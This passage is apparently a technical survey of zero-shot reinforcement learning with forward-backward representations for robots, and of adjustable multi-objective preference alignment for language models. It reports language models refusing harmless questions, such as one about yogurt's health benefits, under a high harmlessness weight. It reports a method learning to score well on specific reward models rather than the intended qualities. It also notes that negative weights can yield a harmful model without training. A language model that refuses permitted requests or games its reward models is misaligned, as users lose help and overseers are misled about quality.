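In general, an exact FB representation needs as many dimensions as there are states, and infinitely many in a continuous space. Real systems use between about 50 and a few hundred. With d dimensions, the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the d-dimensional span of B. The agent still computes a z for any other reward, but it is the same z as for some reward inside the span, so the operator gets no warning that part of the reward has been ignored.

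A few dimensions are enough for some purposes. In an example from Touati and colleagues, an agent on a ring of cells has to reach any cell on request. Two features, the sine and cosine of the cell's angle, are sufficient, although the obvious design has one per cell. Suppose the ring is a clock face with twelve cells and the stored data covers them evenly. A reward at 3 o'clock gives a z that points towards 3. The agent then acts as if the reward were highest at 3 and fell gradually towards 9, so it takes the shortest way to 3 and stays there.

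Those two dimensions are not enough for some other rewards. If 2 and 4 o'clock are each worth 1, the resulting z also points towards 3, so the agent stands at 3 and earns nothing. If 3 and 9 o'clock are each worth 1, their contributions cancel, so z is zero and every action appears equally good. Adding the sine and cosine of twice the angle fixes the case of 3 and 9 but not that of 2 and 4, because the reward that z represents still peaks at 3.

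FB training selects the dimensions that best reproduce the successor measures overall. As a result, it captures broad differences in where the agent will go better than fine distinctions between neighbouring states. Touati and colleagues say that theory does not yet explain precisely how this selection affects performance on later tasks.

### What the data and the state must contain

FB also depends on the stored data. If the corridor robot's data never included cell 2, the reward there would not enter the average that defines z. In the example above, z would contain only the penalty for cell 1, and the robot would never go right. The robot also could not learn F for a cell with no data, because F divides by ρ.

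The derivation also assumes that the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. This assumption fails for the original two-item corridor. A robot that has just collected A is in the same state as one that has been standing in cell −1 for a long time, since A is gone and B remains in both cases. If that state gave a reward of 1, the robot would receive it at every step, so standing there forever would be worth 10. If the state after collecting A and then B also gave 1 per step, going on to B would be worth 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29, so the robot would stay in cell −1.

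Touati and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and say it is not essential. The designer can add "collected an item on this step" to the state, or let B also depend on the action.

Designers can also restrict B's input. In some of the 2021 experiments, F received images but B received only the agent's position. The agent had less to learn and could handle any reward that depended only on position, linear or not. But it could not handle rewards based on anything else in the image, so the designer had again decided in advance what the operator could ask for.

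### The first systematic comparison

Touati and colleagues tested FB against ten successor-feature methods that differed in how they learned their reward features. The thirteen tasks included reaching goals in a maze and making simulated robots walk, run, flip or jump. Each method trained on stored data from exploring agents, without rewards. It then received either rewards for 10,000 states or, in the maze, the goal, and had to act. For comparison, the researchers trained a standard algorithm, TD3, separately on each task, using the same data with that task's rewards.

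On average, FB achieved 81 percent of TD3's score, or 85 percent with the best of three data sets. The next-best method, which used Laplacian features, averaged 74 percent. These features vary smoothly between states that follow each other. On a ring, for example, they are sines and cosines. Only FB and the Laplacian method did well across all the tasks and data sets.

The maze shows why good descriptions of a state can be bad reward features. The state was already just the agent's position (x, y), so an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input, could not produce more useful features. A reward that is a weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction. It can reward moving north-east but can't single out a spot in the middle of the maze as the goal, and the agents with these features failed.

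Poor data limited both FB and TD3, so comparing them measures how much performance FB lost by training without the reward, not how well it did in absolute terms. On one data set, even TD3 did badly on all the tasks for a four-legged robot. All the environments were also deterministic and fairly simple.

### Adding human motion

A humanoid is much harder to control, because random exploration mostly makes it fall over. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) warn that with poor data, FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. Their method, FB-CPR, lets the agent collect its own data in simulation and uses recordings of human movement to steer the agent towards useful behaviour.

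FB-CPR turns each recorded motion into a task vector by averaging B over its frames. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state and a task vector and learns to tell whether the state came from the recording or from the agent's policy for that vector. The agent earns an extra reward for states that the discriminator mistakes for the recording. If Q_D is the predicted total of this extra reward, the policy maximizes

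F(s, a, z)·z + αQ_D(s, a, z)

The first term represents the operator's request, and the second favours human-like movement. Training fixes α, so the operator can't change the balance between the two terms through z. They may conflict when a request calls for movements unlike those in the recordings.

Meta used FB-CPR to train a simulated humanoid with 69 controls on about 29 hours of motion capture, then tested it on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 unfamiliar motions. Across the rewards, the model scored 61 percent as high as TD3 agents trained from scratch for each one, and a larger model scored 72 percent as high. A planner with access to the true simulator scored about 18 percent more than the smaller model, but needed at least 30 minutes for an episode that took FB-CPR 12 seconds.

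Reward scores may understate how well the humanoid did what people wanted. Fifty people compared video clips and found that FB-CPR and TD3 completed the reward tasks about equally often. They judged FB-CPR's movements more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3's in 4 percent. A reward for moving forwards at a certain speed doesn't specify what the arms should do, and FB-CPR learns such details from the recordings.

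They can only do so for movements similar to those in the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the humanoid struggled with tasks far from the motion-capture data, such as moving on the ground, and sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It also sensed only its own body, so it could not navigate a room or pick something up, whatever the reward.

### BFM-Zero on a real robot

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, adapted FB-CPR to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints. They trained it entirely in simulation, using 40 motion recordings that each lasted several minutes. An operator can prompt the finished policy in three ways:

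- **By reward.** The system computes the reward for a large sample of stored states, 400,000 in the standard set-up, and averages B(s)r(s) to get z.
- **By pose.** For a target state g, z = B(g). This is the task vector for a reward that is zero everywhere except at g.
- **By motion.** The system adds up B over the next few frames of the target motion and updates z as the motion proceeds.

Because z is an average of rewards times B, the task vector for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the individual rewards' task vectors. The operator can therefore combine "walk backwards" and "raise the arms" and adjust their relative weights without retraining.

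The real robot senses its joints, its rotation and the direction of gravity, but not everything the simulator tracks. Li and colleagues gave the policy only these measurements and a short history of them, while the networks that evaluated the policy during training received the full simulated state. They also varied the simulated physics, including the robot's mass, friction and sensor noise, and pushed the robot at random, so that the policy would not rely on one set of conditions.

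The method also added penalties for behaviour that could damage or destabilize the robot: reaching the limits of a joint, abrupt changes of action, contact between body parts, badly angled feet, rolling ankles and slipping feet. The policy maximizes the sum of F·z, the term for human-like movement and a term for the predicted penalties. A prompt can't turn the penalties off, but the policy may still incur one if it gains enough on the other terms.

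Removing the penalties made the real robot highly unstable. It used large control inputs that the simulator did not model accurately, and it placed its feet less precisely than in simulation. In simulation, the penalties made little visible difference and some scores improved without them, so an engineer who looked only at simulated task scores would have had no reason to keep the penalties.

### What the robot lost and what it could do

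To measure how much performance is lost by preparing for the real world, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealized one. They trained and ran the idealized model under fixed physics with access to the full state, and the deployable model under randomized physics with access only to what the robot can sense. They tested both models on 24 rewards, each between 0 and 1 per step, over 500 steps.

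| | Idealized model | Deployable model | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward score (higher is better) | 299.3 | 221.9 | 25.9% |
| Pose error (lower is better) | 1.029 | 1.139 | 10.7% |
| Tracking error (lower is better) | 1.075 | 1.102 | 2.5% |

The model and the test conditions changed together, so these numbers don't show how much of the loss came from limited sensing and how much from harder physics. The deployable model's reward score was 207.3 in a different simulator.

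Performance fell most with reward prompts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because many of the rewards were sparse, so small mistakes can greatly lower the score, and because computing z from randomized data is less reliable. When they recomputed z for the reward "stand still" with different samples of states, a few of the resulting policies did very badly.

The sample matters because the derivation assumes that the states in the average have the same distribution ρ as in training. Sampling from a different distribution effectively changes the reward. Suppose the sample for the empty corridor contains cell 1 twice as often as the training data and cell 2 one-tenth as often. The robot then acts as if the reward were −1 in cell 1 and only 0.1 in cell 2. Going right is now worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, so the robot stays in cell 0, although the operator specified the same reward as before.

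In a further test, Li and colleagues similarly found that the quality of a policy depended on which states were sampled. States from the motion recordings produced better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, which the recordings cover well, while states from the agent's own training produced better policies for turning on the spot, crouching and walking low. They do not resolve how to choose the best sample for a given reward.

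With a single model, the real robot followed dances, sports movements and walking styles, including motions extracted from ordinary video. It moved between target poses in sequence and came close to a pose it could not physically reach. Reward prompts made it sit, crouch, walk at a set velocity, raise its arms, or walk while raising its arms. When people kicked it, pushed it or pulled it to the ground, it recovered and returned to the pose it had been holding.

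Most of this evidence is qualitative. Li and colleagues measured tracking error on the real robot for six motions. It averaged 1.141, compared with 0.804 in the randomized simulation. Each figure combines the errors of 29 joints into the length of a vector, so the typical error per joint is found by dividing by √29. This gives about 12 degrees on the real robot and 9 in simulation. Li and colleagues describe the gap as only 0.0117 radians per joint, but they reach roughly this figure by mistakenly dividing by 29. They do not report reward scores from the real robot.

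### Correcting a task vector

If the computed task vector z works badly, an operator can search for a better one without changing the network's weights. Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg mass to the robot's torso and prompted the robot to stand on one leg. With the original z, it lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. They searched for a better z with the cross-entropy method, which tries many task vectors near the current one, keeps the best few and samples again around those. With the resulting z, the robot stood on one leg for more than 15 seconds. For a leap on a surface with different friction, a similar search over a sequence of task vectors cut the tracking error by about 29 percent.

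The search ran in the simulator, so this kind of correction requires a simulator that reproduces the new conditions well enough. It is also no longer zero-shot, because the system has to try candidates before it acts.

The same search helped to explain a failure in models with very long task vectors. Li and colleagues trained models of several sizes and tested them on unfamiliar motions and on rewards, this time computing z from the recordings:

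| Dimensions of z | Tracking error | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.396 | 213.8 |
| 128 | 1.051 | 264.0 |
| 256 | 0.981 | 273.1 |
| 512 | 0.923 | 307.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.899 | 252.4 |

Tracking kept improving with more dimensions, but the reward score fell at 1,024. After a search over the task vector z on some of the reward tasks, the largest model matched or outperformed those with 32 and 256 dimensions. It had learned the required behaviour, but the averaging formula had not produced the right task vector. When a reward prompt fails, such a search can therefore help an engineer tell whether the task vector is wrong or the model lacks the skill.

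### Simpler features

FB learns its features and policies together, so errors in one can spoil the other. RLDP, introduced in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026), learns them separately. It first trains the features so that a network can predict those of the next few states from the current state's features and the agent's actions. It then freezes the features and learns the successor measures and policies.

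Prediction alone made the features of different states increasingly similar, because similar features are easy to predict. RLDP counters this with a penalty that keeps the features varied:

‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

The penalty is zero when the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average. RLDP had a higher average score than FB on nine of sixteen simulated control tasks and a lower one on the other seven. It did worst relative to FB at making a two-legged robot flip, scoring 493 to FB's 977. With only four training runs per method, many of the smaller differences may be noise.

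The advantage was clearer on data that covered a narrow range of behaviour, where RLDP outperformed all the alternatives on five of six tasks. FB's loss relies on estimates of what would happen if the agent took the action its current policy prefers, even if the data contains no such action, and errors in these estimates also distort B. RLDP's features depend only on actions in the data. But the policies still need data about whatever the operator will ask for, and in these tests every method needed an extra term to keep its actions close to the recorded ones.

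### Choosing task vectors for training

Many zero-shot methods draw their training task vectors uniformly from a sphere. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) that most of these vectors are nearly useless in high dimensions. A robot's body limits what it can do, so the feature totals it can achieve vary in only a few directions. A random task vector is almost perpendicular to those directions, so nearly every policy earns about the same return on that task.

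They prove that the variance of returns between policies, averaged over random unit task vectors, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

where the λs measure how much the achievable totals vary in each direction. If the sum stays the same while d rises from 50 to 1,000, the variance falls by a factor of 20, and the differences that the agent has to learn from may disappear in the noise.

The remedy takes short stretches of the stored data, computes the discounted sum of features over each, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then fits a smooth distribution to these vectors and draws training tasks from it. This improved zero-shot scores by 20 percent on average and helped in 13 of 15 comparisons. At 750 and 1,000 dimensions, uniform sampling almost completely failed for two of the three simulated robots, while this method remained fairly stable. FB-CPR and BFM-Zero already draw some of their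 task vectors from recorded motions, which may partly explain why BFM-Zero could use 512 dimensions.

Bonin and colleagues found that training on achieved trade-offs instead of requested ones could make an agent neglect most preferences. Bendib and colleagues also train on what an agent has achieved, but in their tests, mixing in uniform task vectors usually made the results worse. This may be because their test tasks were ordinary movements, such as walking and jumping, which the stored data was likely to contain. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect behaviour that is feasible but rare in the data. The agent could therefore perform worse when an operator requests something unusual.

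### Reward-free training for known objectives

In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) argue that preparing an agent for every reward can help even when the designer already knows the objectives and only their weights will vary. They reason that an agent that learns to pursue many rewards also learns more about its environment.

With FB, switching between preferences takes a single matrix multiplication. If R is the vector of rewards for the separate objectives and w contains the preference weights, then

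z = E[B(R·w)] = E[BRᵀ]w

Each column of the matrix E[BRᵀ] is the task vector for one objective alone. If the corridor's two columns are z_A and z_B, making B worth three times as much as A gives the task vector z = z_A + 3z_B.

Chen and colleagues found that plain FB did poorly on multi-objective problems. With two objectives, the task vectors for all possible preferences lie in a plane, however many dimensions z has. Random task vectors rarely fall near it, so the agent spends most of its training on irrelevant rewards. But if it trains only on vectors in the plane, it explores too little, especially early on, when B is still inaccurate.

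They solve this by drawing a random preference and computing z from a small random batch of stored steps. The resulting vectors scatter around the correct ones, so the agent trains on relevant rewards and some variations of them. An additional loss trains F·z to predict the return from the rewards the agent actually observes. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier multi-objective methods on various standard tasks, especially when training included few preferences. Because the agent sees the separate rewards during training, this version gives up some of the preparation for unforeseen objectives that motivated FB.

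### When the reward has no formula

Computing the task vector z requires the reward for a sample of states, which nobody can supply in advance if the reward is a person's reaction or a changing electricity price. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose that the agent look for the right task vector while it acts. The agent can explore using the trained policy, which can already reach many parts of the environment on request, whereas wandering at random could take a very long time to find any reward.

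At each step, the algorithm estimates the task vector from the rewards so far. It then scores different task vectors the policy could follow, each by its predicted return plus a bonus for visiting features whose reward is still uncertain. If the features mark different areas of a room, for example, the bonus for an area shrinks as the agent spends time there. The agent explores at first and later concentrates on what has earned reward, without changing the policy's weights.

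Bagot and colleagues tested this on a 9 × 9 grid as a proof of concept. Choosing the best task vector by gradient descent was unstable even on this small grid, so they sampled random candidates instead.

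## Adjustable preferences in language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After training a model to imitate text, developers often adjust it by reinforcement learning against reward models, which are networks that score a response for a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. To train a reward model r, they collect pairs of responses to a prompt x and ask people which is better. If people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, training minimizes

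−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the logistic function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The developers then train the language model π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes drift from a reference model π_ref, usually the same model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores too highly.

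When several qualities matter, the usual reward is again a weighted sum, w·r. Here r contains the reward models' scores instead of reward features, and the scores are given only once, at the end of the response. Training a separate model for each weighting takes a lot of computation. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), training one model for each of eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness took 102 hours in total on a high-end graphics processor.

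Researchers have three main ways to make preference weights adjustable after training. They can give the weights to a single model as an input. They can train one model per quality and average the models' parameters, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Rewarded soups*. Or they can run the separate models side by side and mix their next-token predictions, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call multi-objective decoding in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

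### Why multiplying the models works

Mixing has a mathematical justification that comes from the drift penalty. For a fixed prompt, treat the whole response y as a single action. The training objective is then

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^{r(y)/β}))

The right side is largest when π(y) is proportional to the expression it is divided by, so the best model is

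π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^{r(y)/β}

Suppose each single-quality model πᵢ is the best one for its own reward rᵢ. Raising each model to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

∏ πᵢ(y)^{wᵢ} ∝ π_ref(y)^{Σwᵢ} × e^{Σwᵢrᵢ(y)/β}

If the weights add up to 1, this equals π_ref(y) e^{w·r(y)/β}, which is the best model for the weighted reward.

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, X and Y. The helpfulness model gives X a probability of 0.8, and the harmlessness model gives it 0.2. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, X gets 0.8^0.75 × 0.2^0.25 ≈ 0.566 and Y gets 0.2^0.75 × 0.8^0.25 ≈ 0.283. Dividing each value by their sum gives X a probability of 2/3.

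As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 1, the probability of X increases smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8. The drift penalty prevents sudden jumps like the delivery robot's in the same way that CAPQL's bonus for randomness does.

The penalty also makes the single-quality models informative enough to combine. In an example from Shi and colleagues, four responses have the reward pairs (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Without a penalty, each model always gives the response that scores highest on its quality. The two models then can't show that the third response is the best compromise at equal weights, because swapping the scores of the third and fourth would leave both models unchanged. With the penalty, comparing a model's probability for any response with the reference model's gives that response's score up to a constant. The models therefore record each quality separately, much as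 successor features do.

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that if the log-probability of every response is within L of its ideal value, the combined model loses at most 2e^C × L, where C limits how far the models are from the reference. This condition is hard to meet for long responses, because a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. Errors of 0.01 per token, all in the same direction, add up to 1.28 over 128 tokens.

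### One token at a time

Multi-objective decoding multiplies the models' probabilities for the next token and normalizes at each step, because there are too many possible responses to normalize the product over all of them. Multiplying and normalizing this way is the same as taking a weighted sum of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

The result is only approximate. Suppose a reply opens with either "Sure" or "Sorry", and both models choose each opening half the time. After "Sorry" they end the reply in the same way. After "Sure", the helpfulness model gives instructions 90 percent of the time and safety advice 10 percent of the time, and the harmlessness model does the reverse. These are the probabilities at equal weights:

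| Response | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Exact product | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then instructions | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| "Sure", then advice | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| "Sorry" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The exact product favours "Sorry" because both models give the rest of that reply a high probability. The token-by-token rule chooses the opening without taking the rest into account. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) identifies the factor missing from this rule, which accounts for the models' continuations. Each model's probability for "Sure" is based on that same model writing the rest of the reply. Adding up the corridor robot's best returns for A alone and B alone failed for a similar reason.

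*PoEM* (2026) corrects the token-by-token rule exactly by multiplying each response's probability by the normalizing constants from all its steps, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the constant is 0.6 after "Sure" and 1 everywhere else. In the experiments, however, this correction hardly changed the combined reward. In all six settings, the token-by-token version was closer than the exact product to a model trained directly for the combined objective. Errors in the single-quality models may therefore matter more in practice than the token-by-token shortcut.

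In the 2024 experiments, multi-objective decoding generally achieved better trade-offs than averaging parameters. When three qualities were weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8 percent higher. It did worse than separately trained models at balancing harmlessness and humour.

The derivation requires the weights to add up to 1, but some of them can be negative. When Shi and colleagues changed the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from (1, 0) to (4, −3), the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −13.78 while helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68. Anyone who can set negative weights can therefore obtain a harmful model without training one.

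The main practical drawback is that every model must process every token. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reduces this computation for a related method, in which value models predict how much reward each possible next token will lead to. It averages the value models' parameters beforehand, so the system runs only one merged value model alongside the base model. *MAVIS* (2025) also learns a value model for each quality, and presents this as a solution to the token-level problem. However, each value model predicts reward as if the rest of the response will serve only that quality, so a weighted sum of them has the same flaw as before.

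Researchers still use the basic idea of mixing logits. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains one model towards each reward and another towards poor responses, then combines all their logits.

### Averaging parameters

Rewarded soups avoid the cost of running several models. The developer starts from one pretrained model and trains a copy for each reward, giving parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. For weights λ, the user runs a single network with parameters λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

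A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the derivation above does not justify averaging the parameters of different models. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. It returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of parameters gives a = b = 0, and the network then returns zero for every input. Shi and colleagues point out that this can happen in the attention layers of language models, where flipping the signs of two matrices leaves their product unchanged. However, if the models differ only in their final linear layer, averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the logits.

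Rame and colleagues instead use the working hypothesis that the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores. They prove that this approximately holds when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with a certain shared structure. Treating the rewards this way is reasonable only if training has moved the parameters very little. A shared pretrained starting point helps keep the models close together, and the hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

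Rame and colleagues found that, in experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged models did nearly as well as separately trained ones. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit summaries, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for separate training. Averaging failed in the 2024 experiments with strongly negative weights. At (5, −4), far outside the region between the trained models, the averaged network repeated one word.

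Bone Soups, a 2025 method, trains the original models on mixtures of rewards, such as 70 percent helpfulness and 30 percent harmlessness, instead of single rewards. Lee and colleagues found that its range of outcomes collapsed for some mixtures, including the 60:40 split its developers had recommended.

### Choosing which weights to train on

A language model that takes preference weights as input is a preference-conditioned policy. Lee and colleagues write the weights as ordinary text at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each quality.

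As with robots, the choice of training weights affects performance. Lee and colleagues compared three fixed distributions of weights. The one concentrated on balanced weights worked best for the pair harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Average performance can also hide poor results for some weights. If 10 percent of the sampled weights are difficult, a model that loses one point on those and gains one point on the rest still improves its average by 0.8 points.

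Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one adjustable parameter per quality and can favour balanced or extreme weights. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw eight sets of weights, generate a response for each and compute the weighted scores.
2. Adjust the distribution so that weights with low scores become more likely.
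3. Draw new weights from it for 64 prompts and train the language model on them.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with four methods on BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions. Two of them train a single model that takes the preference as an input. Panacea builds the weights into the network's layers, while Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt and learns from examples instead of by reinforcement learning. The results for harmlessness and helpfulness were:

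| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score for the worst-served preference | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.760 | 9.0 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.407 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.293 | 18.5 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.315 | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.024 | 20.1 |

MAESTRO's lead over the other methods was much smaller on Reddit summaries, where its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups. The quality and faithfulness scores from that task's two reward models were almost independent, so there was little conflict between the two objectives.

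A model can score low at some weights even when more training there would not help. With weights on A and B that add up to 1, even a perfect corridor robot gets its lowest score, 0.819, at (0.332, 0.668). An algorithm that selects the weights with low scores would keep returning to that point, although the robot had nothing left to learn there. MAESTRO scores each response relative to the rest of its batch, which puts the reward models on a common scale but does not solve this problem. Comparing the model with a specialist trained for the same weights would solve it, but requires training the specialists.

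### Weights that depend on the prompt

A user may not know how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a particular question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. They take responses that people preferred, score each one with every reward model and convert the scores into weights with the softmax function:

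wₖ = e^{rₖ/τ} / Σⱼ e^{rⱼ/τ}

A quality gets a large weight if the preferred response scored highly on it. The language model trains with the predicted weights, which can also serve as defaults when the user doesn't specify any.

Liu and colleagues compared predicted weights with fixed equal ones on UltraFeedback, a set of varied prompts with ratings for four qualities. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a judge model preferred the equal-weight model's responses to GPT-4o's 44.8 percent of the time, after correcting for length, and those of the model with predicted weights 50.4 percent of the time. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, the win rate rose from 44.2 to 63.5 percent. However, the equal-weight model was a weak baseline on Arena-Hard, where the model had scored 48.5 before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage, but their theorem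 gives only lower bounds on how far each method falls short of the best possible, and even a lower bound near zero does not show that the shortfall is small.

A more basic problem with the formula is that the predicted weights depend partly on an arbitrary zero point, unless the designer fixes it for each reward model. The loss that trains a reward model uses only differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a preferred response scores 1 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness. With τ = 1, the formula gives weights of 0.12 and 0.88. If all the harmlessness scores were 3 points higher, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

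*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula only as a rough guide. Its weight network trains together with the language model. In each round, the language model generates responses using the predicted weights and learns from the best 70 percent. The weight network then learns to predict weights that make these responses more likely, while staying fairly close to the formula's weights. Using the formula's weights directly gave worse results than using random weights, which is evidence against treating a preferred response's scores as a record of what people wanted.

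Meta-Aligner uses a small network to convert the preference weights into a vector, which it adds to the language model's last hidden state, just before the final layer. Because that layer is linear, a given change in the preference weights shifts each token's logit by the same amount at every position in every response. This can make "sorry" more likely wherever it is already plausible, but the direct effect on the logits is the same for a dangerous request as for a safe one, so any sensitivity to context has to come from the rest of the model.

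Xu and colleagues tested models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Meta-Aligner outperformed the other methods on most pairs of qualities but performed about as well as rewarded soups when the two objectives were different measures of summary quality.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more cautious method for users who haven't stated a preference. At each step, the method finds the weights under which the expected result would be worst, then chooses the continuation that does best under them. This protects the lowest-scoring quality but doesn't let the user favour another one.

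### Following intermediate weights

A model that behaves correctly with preference weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) may still respond poorly to weights in between. *MATO* (2026) tested this by varying the weight on helpfulness relative to humour in steps of 0.2. Separately trained models, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding all produced smooth, well-spread trade-offs. Methods that described the preferences in a prompt, without training for them, scored well overall, but their results were unevenly spread.

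Other experiments contradict the favourable result for Rewards-in-Context. Xu and colleagues found that raising a quality's weight sometimes lowered its score. Lee and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply when they rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training. They suggest that the model had learned to score well on particular reward models instead of improving the qualities those models were meant to measure. MAESTRO remained ahead under the new reward models.

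Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, a method that takes the weights in the prompt and learns from comparisons between pairs of responses. Its outputs hardly varied with the weights, even after several rounds of training. If both responses in a pair are equally harmless, changing the weight on harmlessness doesn't change which one wins, so the model learns nothing about that weight from that pair. The original developers had reported a good spread of outputs with a larger model and longer training, so the smaller set-up may explain the failure.

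The drift penalty may also make a single model less responsive. If a model ignores its preference weights and trains on two qualities with an average weight of one half each, each quality counts only half as much relative to the penalty as it would in a model trained on that quality alone. To compensate, Lee and colleagues divided the penalty by the number of qualities, which improved the results. They take this as a sign that MAESTRO had not fully learned to use the weights, although they had also loosened a separate limit on drift in those runs.

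Mixing models can also hurt performance at intermediate weights. Shi and colleagues combined a coding model, which scored 41.7 on a coding test, with two general assistants, which scored 26.2 and 27.4. A nearly equal mixture scored 22.0, lower than any of the three alone, but putting 75 percent of the weight on the coding model raised the score to 45.1. The derivation doesn't cover this case, because developers had trained the coding model on examples, without a reward or a drift penalty.

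### From robots to text

Text generation avoids some of the difficulties of robot control. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so the model doesn't have to learn how its actions change the state. But the reward normally covers only one response, not how the user replies or what they do with the answer. A model can therefore follow its preference weights perfectly within each response and still serve the user badly over a whole conversation.

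The problem of units also applies to language models, because reward models have arbitrary scales. The limit on what an operator can request applies too, but less strictly, because a user can name a new quality in words. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness, changing only the text of the prompt. It covered most of the range of a model trained for that pair, and its range was four to five times as wide as that of the original model with the same prompts. Because both pairs included helpfulness, the result is weaker evidence for entirely new objectives.

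The features are also less reliable, because a reward model is a learned proxy, whereas a robot's count of parcels is usually right. In Lee and colleagues' tests on another set of conversations, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions about topics such as the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness reward model penalized them.

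## Setting and changing the preference at run time

Users of Lee and colleagues' language model state the weights in the prompt, which works only if they know what the weights should be. A robot operator who doesn't know the right weights can adjust them by hand while watching the robot, fit them to observed rewards, or infer them from demonstrations or a few trial runs. Designers can also train a second policy to choose the weights.

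### Fitting the weights to rewards

Someone who can't name the weights may still be able to reward individual events. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those rewards, by minimizing the following sum over the recorded steps:

Σ(r − φ·w)²

Suppose the corridor robot receives 2 for collecting A, −1 for collecting B and 0 for every other step. The weights w = (2, −1) reproduce these rewards exactly, and under them the robot fetches A and stays there. (FB's average over stored states serves the same purpose.)

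Now suppose the record contains four pick-ups of A and none of B. Any weight on B fits equally well, because B's feature was 0 at every step. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds λ‖w‖² to the sum and so favours small weights. With λ = 1, the result is w = (1.6, 0). The low weight on A does no harm here, but the 0 for B looks the same as a 0 based on evidence that B doesn't matter. Under these weights, fetching A and stopping is worth 1.6, and so is fetching A and then B. The robot may therefore collect B, which lowers its true return from 2 to 2 − 0.729 = 1.271.

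Scores for whole trips can mislead even when the robot has collected B. If it fetched both items on every recorded trip and the operator scored each trip 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the scores. A lightly regularized fit gives about (0.5, 0.5), and the robot treats B as valuable. An engineer can detect both problems by computing the eigenvalues of Σφφᵀ over the data. An eigenvalue near zero means the data hardly constrain some combination of the weights. With no pick-ups of B, that combination is the weight on B, and with whole-trip scores it is the difference between the two weights.

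### When a good fit gives the wrong behaviour

Even with plenty of data, a small regression error does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the robot has a single feature that counts As and Bs together, and the record contains 99 As worth 2 each and one B worth −1. The best fit is 1.97 per item, which leaves only about 2 percent of the squared reward unexplained. But the robot will then fetch B on every trip. The error is small because B is rare in the record, but the return depends on how often the new policy collects B.

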